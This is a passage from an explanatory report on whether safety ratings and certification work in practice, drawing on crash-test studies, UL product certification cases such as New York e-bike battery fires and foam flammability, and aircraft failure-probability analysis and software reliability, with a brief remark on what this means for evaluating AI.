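Lie and Tingvall found no significant difference between star groups when they included minor injuries. The earlier of the two later comparisons found a significant difference of 10 ± 2.5 percent for all injuries, less than half the difference for serious ones. This is roughly what one would expect from the test's design. Euro NCAP crashes cars at high speed and rewards designs that keep the driver alive and out of hospital. A stronger passenger compartment does little for someone who bruises a shoulder in a slow collision. And if a better car reduces a driver's injury from a broken skull to a mild concussion, the driver still counts as injured.

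Police also classify some injuries as minor even though they can cause lasting pain. Lie and Tingvall were concerned about neck injuries of this kind and wanted Euro NCAP to give them more attention. Euro NCAP added tests for rear-end crashes in 2009. Kullgren and colleagues later found that five-star cars had a 42 ± 4 percent lower risk of injuries leading to permanent impairment. This is encouraging, but it does not separate the effect of the new tests from that of other changes in car design.

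Lie and Tingvall found no sign that cars built to do well in high-speed crash tests hurt their drivers more in gentler crashes, though their method could not cover very slow impacts. Some people had feared that these cars would be stiffer and so cause more injuries at lower speeds.

### The insurers' ratings

The largest estimate comes from the United States, where IIHS compared its own offset-test ratings with 12 years of fatal crash records. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that, in head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the odds of death were about 74 percent lower for drivers of vehicles rated good than for drivers of those rated poor (confidence limits 28 to 91 percent). A broader comparison, of similar vehicles in all kinds of two-vehicle crash, found a 34 percent reduction that was not statistically significant.

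In *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004), IIHS told the public that drivers of vehicles rated good were "about 74 percent less likely to die", but that figure is the reduction in the odds of death, which is larger than the reduction in risk. Suppose that 60 percent of drivers of vehicles rated poor died in these crashes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Cutting the odds by 74 percent gives 0.39 to 1, or a 28 percent chance of death, so the risk falls by 53 percent. This is still a large benefit, but the difference matters when comparing the study with Kahane's.

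Most of the favourable evidence comes from people and organisations with ties to the tests. Kahane worked for NHTSA, IIHS was assessing its own ratings, and Tingvall later chaired Euro NCAP. GAO, which had no such stake, found the weakest relationship, though in the same direction.

### Why a group average does not settle the risk of one model

None of these studies shows that a particular five-star car is safer than a particular four-star one. Kahane did not attempt an analysis by model because there were far too few crashes. The 1,036 deaths in GAO's analysis were spread over 884 entries for tested cars, an average of little more than one per entry.

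Suppose drivers of one model are a quarter less likely to die than drivers of another, equally common model. Researchers would need data on nearly 400 deaths in the two models combined to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Both models would probably be out of production before that many people had died.

A single model can also differ from its group for reasons that crash tests don't detect, such as a weakness in a type of collision that the programme does not stage. *Europe’s car safety framework needs ‘overhaul’*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit in Brussels, says that higher ratings go with a lower risk on average, but not in every case. Lie and Tingvall likewise advised against using their result to predict the safety of individual models. A buyer who knows nothing else about two similar cars should still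 choose the one with more stars.

### Did the ratings cause the improvement?

Crash ratings can predict which cars are safer even if the testing has not made any car safer. Lie and Tingvall suggested that makers with high safety standards generally do well in Euro NCAP tests. Those makers might have built the same cars without the tests.

American cars did get safer. Kahane compared drivers in 241 head-on collisions between a car from 1979–82 and one from 1983–91, and found a 22 percent lower risk of death in the newer cars. Over roughly the same period, the share of cars with poor combined scores fell from 49 percent to 9 percent. But Kahane did not attribute the whole improvement to NCAP, because the law had also begun to require airbags or automatic belts. GAO knew that manufacturers treated the NCAP test as a de facto standard, and concluded that the tests had helped make cars safer,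 but could not calculate how much they had contributed.

Euro NCAP has been less cautious. In its anniversary announcement of February 2017, it said that its tests had helped save more than 78,000 lives. A footnote describes the figure as an estimate of car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, based on ETSC's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2016). That report compares each year's road deaths with the number in a starting year, whatever the reasons for the change. By this method, the EU prevented 20,580 deaths between 2011 and 2015. The footnote does not explain how Euro NCAP got from the report to 78,000. If Euro NCAP counted the same way, the total includes people saved by seat belts, speed cameras and better roads.

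What the number covers has also changed. In September 2017 Euro NCAP (2017) reported 76,000 lives saved "as a result" of its tests and the information they gave buyers. A year later Ward's organisation, Global NCAP, credited the ratings and the EU's crash-test law together with saving about 78,000. Both claims can be right only if the law saved almost none of these lives, but Ward argues the opposite.

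ETSC's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009) had produced a much lower estimate, that better crash protection had prevented 10,640 car occupant deaths in ten years. It used Lie and Tingvall's finding that each additional star went with about a 12 percent lower risk, and assumed that new cars made up 7 percent of those on the road. The total grows roughly with the square of the time, as safer cars replace older ones, so the same method would give about 34,000 over 18 years (10,640 × 1.8²), less than half of Euro NCAP's figure.

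Even this estimate has problems. Lie and Tingvall's 12 percent was for fatal and severe injuries together, in collisions between two cars, when no car had five stars. ETSC applied it to deaths alone and to all crashes, although its *Ranking EU Progress on Car Occupant Safety* later reported that 43 percent of car occupant deaths occurred in single-vehicle collisions. The estimate also covers all improvements in crash protection, including those the law required.

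Deaths among other road users offer a rough check on whether safer cars save lives. Car occupant deaths in Europe fell by 55 percent between 2001 and 2012, from 27,700 to 12,345, according to ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* (2016), while deaths among other road users fell by 41 percent. If car occupant deaths had also fallen by only 41 percent, about 4,000 more occupants would have died in 2012. Safer cars probably explain part of the difference, but people were also wearing seat belts more often, which didn't protect pedestrians. British figures reported by WardsAuto, a trade publication, are similar. Between 1997 and 2015, the number of car occupants killed or seriously injured fell by 63 percent, and the number of pedestrians and cyclists by 40 percent.

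### Europe and the United States

A more recent article in WardsAuto says that Euro NCAP's tests reduced fatal collisions in Europe while American figures remained "stubbornly high". Euro NCAP's van Ratingen attributes the difference to political constraints on NHTSA, and a colleague points to weak American protection for pedestrians. They may be right that the American programme is too slow, but a difference between two continents is poor evidence of what ratings achieve, because Americans and Europeans also differ in how far they drive, what they drive, how fast they go and how often they wear seat belts.

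Attributing the gap between Europe and the United States to crash ratings would take much better evidence, because road death rates vary widely even within Europe. Euro NCAP's ratings are available to buyers throughout the EU, yet ETSC found that in 2015 the countries with the highest rates per inhabitant had about three times the rate of those with the lowest. Spain had cut its road deaths by 70 percent since 2001, while Romania and Bulgaria had made slow progress. Cars explain some of the difference, because poorer countries have older ones and import many second-hand. But policing, roads and the economy matter too. ETSC cites an OECD report that attributed as much as two thirds of the fall in deaths between 2008 and 2010 to the economic slowdown.

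### The records behind the studies

Crash tests are unusual because anyone can check their results against so many deaths. The United States has recorded every fatal road crash since 1975, along with vehicle identification numbers. Even so, Kahane started with only 1,006 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts. Of these, 926 had the necessary identification numbers and weights, and in only 396 could both cars be matched to tested models. Kahane's study came out 15 years after NHTSA began the tests.

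GAO had too little data when it tried to include serious injuries. It began with more than 14,000 vehicles from a national sample of crashes, but only 46 cases in its analysis closely resembled the NCAP test. Lie and Tingvall had data on every police-reported collision in Sweden over six years, but still wanted European countries to pool their records so that researchers could study individual car models.

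All of this work required a large number of recorded harms, a way to match each one to a tested product, and designs that stayed on sale largely unchanged for years. A new technology has none of these at first, and general-purpose AI does not have them yet. AI developers can learn a great deal about a test's reliability by running it thousands of times, but they cannot learn whether it is valid without a record of what happened to the people who used the product.

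## What does a UL mark certify, and when has it failed?

A UL mark on a kettle means that samples of the model passed the tests in a safety standard, and that inspectors visit the factory to check that it still makes the same kettle. UL has not tested the individual kettle in the shop. The mark covers only the hazards in the standard, so a kettle that meets the standard can still hurt someone in a way the standard's writers did not foresee.

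It is harder to find out whether marks prevent injuries than whether crash ratings do. American records of fatal crashes identify the car, but records of house fires rarely show whether the appliance that started the fire was certified.

### From hazard to mark

Fire insurers backed UL because they could not judge the risks of electricity. In 1892 the companies insuring the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing to cover it, because the builders were running miles of untried wiring through halls of plaster and jute. They hired William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the fair. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, partly credits his inspections for the insurers' decision to go ahead. The fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, but a fire in its cold-storage building, which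 had a badly designed smokestack, killed 12 firefighters.

Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station in 1894, with money from insurers' associations and $350 of equipment. The staff ran 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000. Over the next three decades they worked out a procedure that certifiers still broadly follow.

The process behind a UL mark begins when someone notices a hazard. UL collected reports of fires and electrocutions and printed them in a monthly journal, partly for its own engineers. A standard then turns the hazard into requirements that a product can pass or fail, such as a limit on how hot a part may get. In the early decades, councils of outside experts, many of them insurers, could approve or reject the engineers' findings. Committees that include manufacturers and other interested groups now write the standards.

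A maker applies for a test and describes its product, and UL decides how many samples it needs. In 1916 a test took a month on average, and some took six. Engineers tried to reproduce the worst conditions a product might meet. In 1923 they heated a safe until it was red-hot and dropped it from a 30-foot crane onto a pile of bricks to find out whether its contents would survive the collapse of a burning building (Greshko, 2025, *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, an article sponsored by UL's research arm). About half the products passed.

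If the samples pass, UL licenses the maker to use its mark. UL has offered labels for individual products since 1906, and label output grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

The last step is to inspect the factory. Without it, a maker could submit a carefully built sample and then switch to cheaper parts. UL's early inspectors had a handbook for each product, checked the first batch and came back regularly. They checked only samples of most goods, but tested every section of fire hose because a single bad length could lead to deaths. Inspectors now arrive without notice, which makes it harder for a factory to prepare a good batch for the visit.

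### A voluntary mark that is hard to refuse

No general American law requires a UL mark, but insurers, electrical inspectors and retailers have all given manufacturers reasons to get one. Insurers were the first to do so. UL sent favourable results to insurance organisations, which could consider them when deciding whether to cover a building. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes, built UL's findings into its rules. States and cities adopt its electrical code as law, and under that code an inspector can reject equipment that no recognised laboratory has certified. Large retailers often refuse uncertified electrical goods because they don't want to be sued over a fire.

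Employers also create pressure for certification, because the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires it for many kinds of equipment used at work. OSHA accepts certificates only from laboratories on its list of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories, which includes UL and competitors such as Intertek, CSA and TÜV.

Insurers also tried to use UL to make flying safer, because they could not stop pilots from performing stunts and had to pay when the planes crashed. From 1921 to 1925 UL, with 33 inspectors, registered pilots, wrote standards for aircraft and certified the finished machines. According to *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA* (Negroni, 2019), this ended because aircraft were going to cross borders and would need airports and other infrastructure, and people wanted the federal government in charge rather than a third party. A 1926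 act then began federal certification.

### Who pays the tester?

For its first two decades UL relied heavily on insurers. They had good reason to want strict tests, because they lost money if UL passed a product that later burned down a building. But some outsiders thought UL served the insurers' agenda, and the insurers' national board worried about lawsuits over UL's work on wire, hoses and acetylene equipment. UL and the board separated their finances in 1917, and UL began to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested.

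A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees has a reason to please them. UL charged the same whether a product passed or failed, so it gained nothing directly from passing one. It also refused to consult on products that had failed, which would have let it earn money from fixing the products it rejected. These rules don't remove the temptation entirely, because a manufacturer that dislikes a result can take its next product elsewhere. But UL also has a reason to be strict. If it passed dangerous products, retailers and inspectors would stop trusting its mark, and the mark would be worth less to the manufacturers that pay for it. This incentive is strong if people find out about mistakes, but much weaker for defects that take ten years to appear or fires that nobody traces to the product.

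Competition between laboratories lowers prices and shortens waiting times, but it also lets manufacturers shop around for a lenient one. Accreditation is meant to limit this. OSHA requires the laboratories on its list to be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test, although they may charge those manufacturers fees. It audits the laboratories and can withdraw recognition. The laboratories also test against the same published standards, so a lenient one would have to skew its results because it can't adopt an easier rule. An auditor can check whether a laboratory has the right equipment and follows its procedures, but will find it much harder to spot a generous judgement in a borderline case.

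After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Sandy Murdock, a former deputy head of the FAA, proposed to Negroni that independent laboratories check aircraft designs at Boeing's expense. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that taking back the work it delegated to manufacturers would require another $1.8 billion and 10,000 more staff. Murdock's plan would avoid that cost and move the checking outside Boeing. But if Boeing could also choose the laboratory, the laboratory would face the same commercial pressure as product testers.

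Robert Day, a reader who commented on Negroni's article, described a different arrangement in the British water industry. Water companies appointed and paid outside specialists to review their work, but the specialists owed a legal duty of care to the regulator. Day thought this worked well for about ten years, until the companies complained about the burden and a new head of the regulator dropped it. One reader's recollection is weak evidence, but the idea that a company can pay a tester who answers to someone else is useful.

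UL has become more commercial. Its testing business became a for-profit company in 2012, and since 2022 UL has been three organisations. UL Solutions tests and certifies products for profit, UL Standards & Engagement is a non-profit that writes the standards, and UL Research Institutes is a non-profit that studies hazards, now including those of AI systems. UL Solutions went public in April 2024, valued at about $7 billion. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares in the offering but kept a controlling stake, so it had a financial interest in the company that tests products against its standards.

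### Has certification made people safer?

*Engineering Progress* credits UL with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths". Better wiring and working fire extinguishers plausibly saved many people, but individual examples don't show how many. When the Iroquois Theater in Chicago burned in 1903, killing 602 people, the staff had extinguishers that were little more than baking soda in a tube. UL later set standards for the chemicals and manufacture of such devices.

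To measure UL certification's effect on fires, researchers would need to compare fire rates for certified and uncertified versions of the same product. Where everyone demands the mark, there are few uncertified versions to study. Fires cost Americans nearly $500 million in 1921, when UL had been issuing labels for 15 years, but much of that loss came from flammable buildings and careless people. National totals like this can't isolate UL's effect, because losses might have been far higher without UL, or about the same.

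### E-bike batteries in New York

The effect of certification is easier to measure in New York City, because the city made UL's standards compulsory for e-bikes on a known date and its fire department (FDNY) counts battery fires. An overcharged or damaged lithium-ion battery can go into thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that continues until the battery explodes and burns. In 2021, lithium-ion batteries started 104 fires in the city, which killed four people, according to FSRI, UL's fire research institute.

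The city's law took effect in September 2023. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Deaths From E-Bike Fires Declining in New York City* (2024), e-bikes sold in the city must meet UL 2849, which covers the whole electrical system, batteries must meet UL 2271, and e-scooters must meet UL 2272. Testing the whole system matters because a sound battery can still overheat on the wrong charger. The law allows accredited laboratories other than UL Solutions to certify products to these standards.

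| Year | Battery fires | Deaths | Measures besides the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | 4 | Before the law |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 | Law in force from September; public education |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 | Nearly 600 inspections; $1 million advertising campaign; trial of battery-swapping stations |
| 2025 | 292 | 1 | Trade-in programme for delivery workers |
| 2026, to mid-November | 406 | 9 | Inspections of more than 200 shops in August and September |

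The fire counts for 2023 and 2024 come from an Audacy report, those for 2025 from Gonella's *Lithium-ion battery caused Bronx fire that killed 11-year-old, FDNY says* (2026), and those for 2026 from WNYC's *Head of NYC Committee on Fire and Emergency Management talks next steps*.

Until this year, the law looked like a success. Deaths fell, and UL Standards & Engagement linked the decline to the law, though the organisation wrote the standards and had an obvious interest in other cities adopting them. But certification should mainly reduce the number of batteries that catch fire, and that number never fell.

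A change in where batteries burned explains part of the drop in deaths. FDNY classed 90 of the fires in 2023 as outdoors, and 133 in 2024. Indoor fires fell 19 percent, from 178 to 144, while deaths fell 67 percent. Deaths per 100 indoor fires dropped from about 10 to about 4. Some of that drop may be luck, because the numbers are small and a single fire can kill several people. But people storing their bikes outside, or no longer charging them next to the front door, would also have produced this pattern, even if no batteries were certified.

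FDNY, which also has an interest here, mostly credited its own campaign. *Impact of FDNY's efforts on lithium-ion battery fire incidents* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) summarises a council hearing at which FDNY's chief fire marshal attributed the decline to safety messages and enforcement. *FDNY reports significant reduction in lithium-ion battery fire fatalities* (citymeetings.nyc, 2025) covers later testimony about the inspections and advertising. A later article by UL Standards & Engagement itself mentions the trade-in programme, the swapping stations and safety training for delivery workers.

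Deaths from all fires followed a similar pattern. By the same point in each year, the city had counted 48 in 2023, 32 in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 46 in 2026, according to CBS News' *Fire deaths in NYC up more than 60% compared to last year*. These totals include battery fires, but the similarity suggests that the law was not the only cause.

By July 2026 there had been 235 battery fires, up from 138 a year earlier (Mixson, 2026, *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026*). Nearly all of the increase was in outdoor fires, which rose from 48 to 137, while indoor fires rose from 90 to 98. In October an e-bike caught fire in a kitchen near the entrance of a Bronx apartment, trapping a family and killing four people. Eight days later, another fire killed six people in Brooklyn. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there (Khalifeh, 2026, *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire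 days after similar blaze*), but investigators had not determined the cause when WNYC reported nine battery deaths for the year. If they attribute the fire to the battery, the total will rise to 15, close to the 18 deaths in 2023.

This does not show that the law failed, because it covers sales and many older batteries are still in use. Lebowitz (2026), in *Everyone Should Be Furious*, quotes people in the trade who think that large numbers of them are now wearing out. A delivery worker may charge a battery several times a day, and it ages a little each time. There had been 87 battery fires in garbage trucks by mid-October, which points to people throwing old batteries away. (Two of the people quoted sell battery swapping or fault detectors, so they gain if the city worries about ageing batteries.)

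Laboratories certify batteries by testing new samples, so a certificate is poor evidence of how safe a battery is after someone has dropped it, soaked it and recharged it for three years. Early city campaigns concentrated on safe charging, but 59 percent of the battery fires in 2023 began when the battery was not charging.

### Products that never met the standard

Many dangerous batteries never passed a test. In a transcript published by the City of New York, city officials said that deaths often involved devices that were already illegal, and that some makers put fake UL stickers on their products. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that the Fly E-Bike chain received 64 summonses in 2023 and 2024 for allegedly selling uncertified batteries or vehicles. In December 2024, a Manhattan e-bike shop burned after FDNY had visited several times and issued violations each time.

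A city has limited power over a product that people can buy elsewhere. In testimony collected by citymeetings.nyc (2025), the FDNY urged federal action at the ports because New Yorkers can cross the river to buy a battery. The firefighters' union was still asking for mandatory national rules in November 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Fire fighters' union pushes battery safety rules after deadly NYC fires* (2026).

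Singapore, which controls its imports, has published the share of device fires that involved noncompliant or modified devices, a figure missing from New York's counts. Over three years, such devices accounted for 77 fires in its public housing, or 72 percent of those involving e-bikes, e-scooters and similar devices, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Statistics for Fires Involving Active Mobility Devices*. If the remaining 30 or so fires all involved compliant devices, and half of the devices in use were compliant, then noncompliant or modified devices were about 2.6 times as likely to catch fire. If 90 percent were compliant, they were about 23 times as likely. Either ratio makes a good case for certification, but nobody can say how good without knowing what share of the devices in use are compliant.

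Singapore has required approval for imported e-bikes and e-scooters since June 2021, but even this did not bring a steady decline in fires. The Star's *Fires involving AMDs up again in Singapore in 2024* (2025) reports that fires involving active mobility devices rose from 55 in 2023 to 67 in 2024, and The Online Citizen's *SCDF reports 26.9% drop in active mobility device fires* (2026) reports that they fell to 49 in 2025.

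Modified bikes are a particular problem because the owner can change what the laboratory tested. *Riding Toward Danger*, a review of research on burns, reports that the London Fire Brigade blames kits that convert ordinary bicycles for almost 40 percent of the e-bike fires it attends. The battery, motor and charger of a converted bike may never have been tested together.

### Hoverboards and the missing standard

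Inspectors and customs officers deal with fake UL marks, but the problem with hoverboards was a missing standard. When these two-wheeled self-balancing boards became a popular Christmas present in 2015, UL had no standard for the complete board, so even an honest manufacturer could not have it certified. A charger or a battery cell could carry its own mark, but that did not show whether the charger would stop charging in time or whether the board's circuits would protect an overheating battery pack.

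The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator for household goods, counted 52 hoverboard fires in 24 states between the start of December 2015 and mid-February 2016. The fires destroyed two homes and a car. UL published requirements for the boards' whole electrical system, UL 2272, in early February, and the commission told makers and importers that boards should meet them. In July 2016, ten companies recalled about half a million boards.

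UL wrote the requirements within months, which is quick for a safety standard, but factories had already sold hundreds of thousands of hoverboards before there was a test for them. UL also learned what to test for partly from the fires. The standard, UL 2272, was still useful afterwards, and New York now applies it to e-scooters.

### Foam that passed the test

A product can meet a standard and still be dangerous. In the early 1970s, manufacturers described plastic foams used in buildings and furniture as "self-extinguishing" or "non-burning". Some of these claims were based on a test in which a laboratory held a small flame to one end of a strip of foam a few inches long. The foam qualified for the description if the flame died out before travelling far.

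Other claims came from a larger test that UL had developed, in which flames spread along the underside of a sample in a 25-foot tunnel. The test produces a flame-spread index, on which cement board scores 0 and red oak about 100, so a material with a low score seems safe. In a later case, the FTC (1987) defined fire-retardant treated wood as wood with an index of 25 or less.

Foam on the walls and ceiling of a room burns differently from a small strip of foam. The surfaces trap heat and radiate it at each other, more foam turns to gas, and the fire can grow very fast. In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, brought a complaint against the plastics industry's trade association and about two dozen companies. It argued that their descriptions and ratings misled buyers about how the foams would burn in a real fire.

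The companies settled the following year. The consent orders called for a hazard alert to people who used the products, according to *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974), an article in a journal for building officials. The industry also agreed to pay $5 million for research into how foams burn.

More factory inspections would not have made the foam burn less fiercely. They would only have confirmed that each batch matched the sample that had passed. A high pass rate could have made things worse, because architects and homeowners trusted the ratings. People discovered the mistake only when they compared the ratings with large fires. The same kind of gap between how a material performs in a test and how it performs in a whole building matters in the case of Grenfell Tower in London.

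Large fire tests were possible long before the foam case. In the early twentieth century, UL tested roofing by aiming 36 burners at a mock-up of a complete roof. Such tests cost far more than lighting a strip of foam, so a laboratory cannot run them on every product, but it can run enough to check whether the cheap test ranks materials in the right order.

Even a realistic fire test would have missed the danger in the first product UL reported on. In March 1894 Merrill tested an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. Merrill agreed that it was fireproof but rejected the moisture claim. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and argues that it saved many lives there. Asbestos also killed people who breathed in its fibres, a danger that the fire laboratory had not thought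 to test for.

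## How does aircraft certification handle failures too rare to test for?

Aircraft certification handles very rare failures mainly by calculation. Individual parts fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and engineers use those rates to calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur. With few exceptions, the regulator also rejects any design in which a single failure could bring down the aircraft, however unlikely that failure seems.

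An aircraft maker has to list what could go wrong with each system and show that the design can handle it. This works well for parts that wear out and break, but much less well for software and for new technology whose failures nobody has seen yet. Similarly, UL's early engineers missed the danger of asbestos fibres because they tested products only against hazards they already knew about.

### The one-in-a-billion target

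The US rule for systems on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers failure conditions, meaning the effects of failures on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Losing every cockpit display is one failure condition, whichever parts caused it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the official guidance on the rule, ranks these conditions by severity and sets a lower acceptable frequency for the more severe ones.

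| Severity | Typical effect | Required likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
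| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the working lives of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, so a failure with a rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time.

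The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

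(1 in 1,000,000) × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was an assumption that nobody had checked by counting. If an aircraft did have 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet of 1,000 would have about nine catastrophic accidents in its lifetime. The FAA stresses that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because it considers aircraft's safety record in service acceptable. That record is a reasonable defence of the method as a whole, but it does not confirm the estimate for any particular failure.

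To get a design approved, the maker must normally assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The maker can disregard a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but can't use probabilities to argue for this. The maker also doesn't have to assume that a part fails at the same moment as an extremely rare operating or environmental condition. Separate rules cover certain other failures, such as jammed flight controls and engine rotors that burst through their casing. The FAA had long expected designers to guard against single failures, but the rule used to mention only probability, as the 2019 text in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* shows. The agency added the single-failure requirement to the rule in August 2024.

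The rule's probability requirements do not cover some emergency exit equipment and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much to estimate how likely a given situation is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment.

### A small fault tree

The analysis begins early in the design with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers consider each function the aircraft must perform, such as steering or supplying power, and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. They then classify each failure condition by severity.

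Two further methods connect these conditions to actual parts. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start with a part and ask what each way it could fail would do to the aircraft. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen together, and add the probabilities of combinations when any one of them would be enough.

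An aircraft might have two flight-control computers, either of which can control it. Losing both would be catastrophic. If each computer fails about once in 100,000 hours and a typical flight lasts five hours, the chance that a given computer fails during a flight is 5 in 100,000. If the computers fail independently, the chance of losing both is the square of this, or 2.5 in a billion per flight. Dividing by five hours gives 0.5 in a billion per flight hour.

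The computers also need electricity. Suppose the main supply fails once in a million hours and a backup then takes over. The backup is normally idle, so it can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. The FAA generally wants the failure rate of such a part, multiplied by the time between checks, to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, a person or an automatic test must check it at least every 100 hours.

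| Way to lose control | Calculation | Rate per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both computers fail | (5 in 100,000)² ÷ 5 hours | 0.5 |
| Main supply fails when the backup is already dead | 1 in 1,000,000 × 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Either of these | 0.5 + 1.0 | 1.5 |

The total is above one in a billion, but the design would probably pass. Failure rates for components are imprecise, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times the target. If mechanics checked the backup only every 1,000 hours, however, the second line would rise to 10 and the design would fail. For this reason, some maintenance checks become legally binding conditions of the aircraft's approval. The maker must also show that avoiding the problem by design, for example by adding a monitor that reveals a failed backup, would be impractical.

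The calculation may also depend on how pilots respond. The FAA does not think anyone can yet usefully estimate the probability of pilot error. The analysis can assume that pilots respond correctly if they can recognise a warning and the response doesn't overload them. This assumption mattered in the 737 MAX crashes.

### When two failures have one cause

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1 percent of computer failures in the example come from something that disables both computers, such as water leaking into the bay they share. Both would then fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 200 times the rate in the table. Adding a third computer to the same bay would not help, because the leak would disable it too.

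The chance of losing both computers can be kept to one in a billion only if shared causes account for no more than 1 in 10,000 computer failures. Checking this from experience would take tens of thousands of recorded failures. The FAA therefore treats two failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic.

To find shared causes of failure, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft to see what a leak or a loose part could damage nearby. They also study outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning, and mistakes that could affect every copy of a part, such as an error in its specification or the same botched repair on two systems. The usual remedies include physically separating systems and giving them separate power supplies. The probabilities in the fault tree depend on this analysis, although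 the analysis itself is qualitative.

### Three billion hours without a failure

A maker could in theory skip the calculation and fly the aircraft until there was enough evidence that the failure was sufficiently rare. We can calculate the flying time this would take with simple statistics.

Suppose a failure happens at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is:

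P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

After n hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. Showing with this confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A test programme of 5,000 hours without a failure would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,700 per hour.

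Redundancy avoids this problem by letting engineers test something easier. In the example, they need to show only that each computer fails about once in 100,000 hours. By the same formula, this takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 computers on test benches could complete in about four months. The remaining improvement in reliability, a factor of many thousands, comes from assuming that the computers fail independently.

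### Why software gets no failure rate

Software does not wear out. A mistake in the code is there from the first flight and causes a failure when a particular input arrives. Two computers running the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment, so a second copy gives no protection against the mistake.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered whether there was any way around the testing problem. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Testing one copy of such a system would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

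One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend in which each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The quickest of the six programs tested would need 45,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond what the experimenters observed.

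Testing faster than real time helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and a laboratory can test an input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 16 months. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests cannot run much faster than real time.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

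Programmers working from the same specification can make mistakes in the same difficult part. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers disputed the experiment's credibility, but later experiments got the same result.

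Even a more favourable experiment could not have shown that the versions were independent enough for an aircraft. Experiments can reveal that versions tend to fail together, but they cannot run long enough to rule it out at the rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about 1,000 times as frequent as independence implies, yet the chance of seeing one in 100 years of continuous testing would be only about 8 percent.

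In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion about the evidence as a whole. Their rule of thumb is that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failing should give it about a half chance of surviving another period of the same length. Other evidence, such as good engineering practice, can justify more confidence, but they did not think all the evidence combined could justify claiming a failure probability as low as one in a billion.

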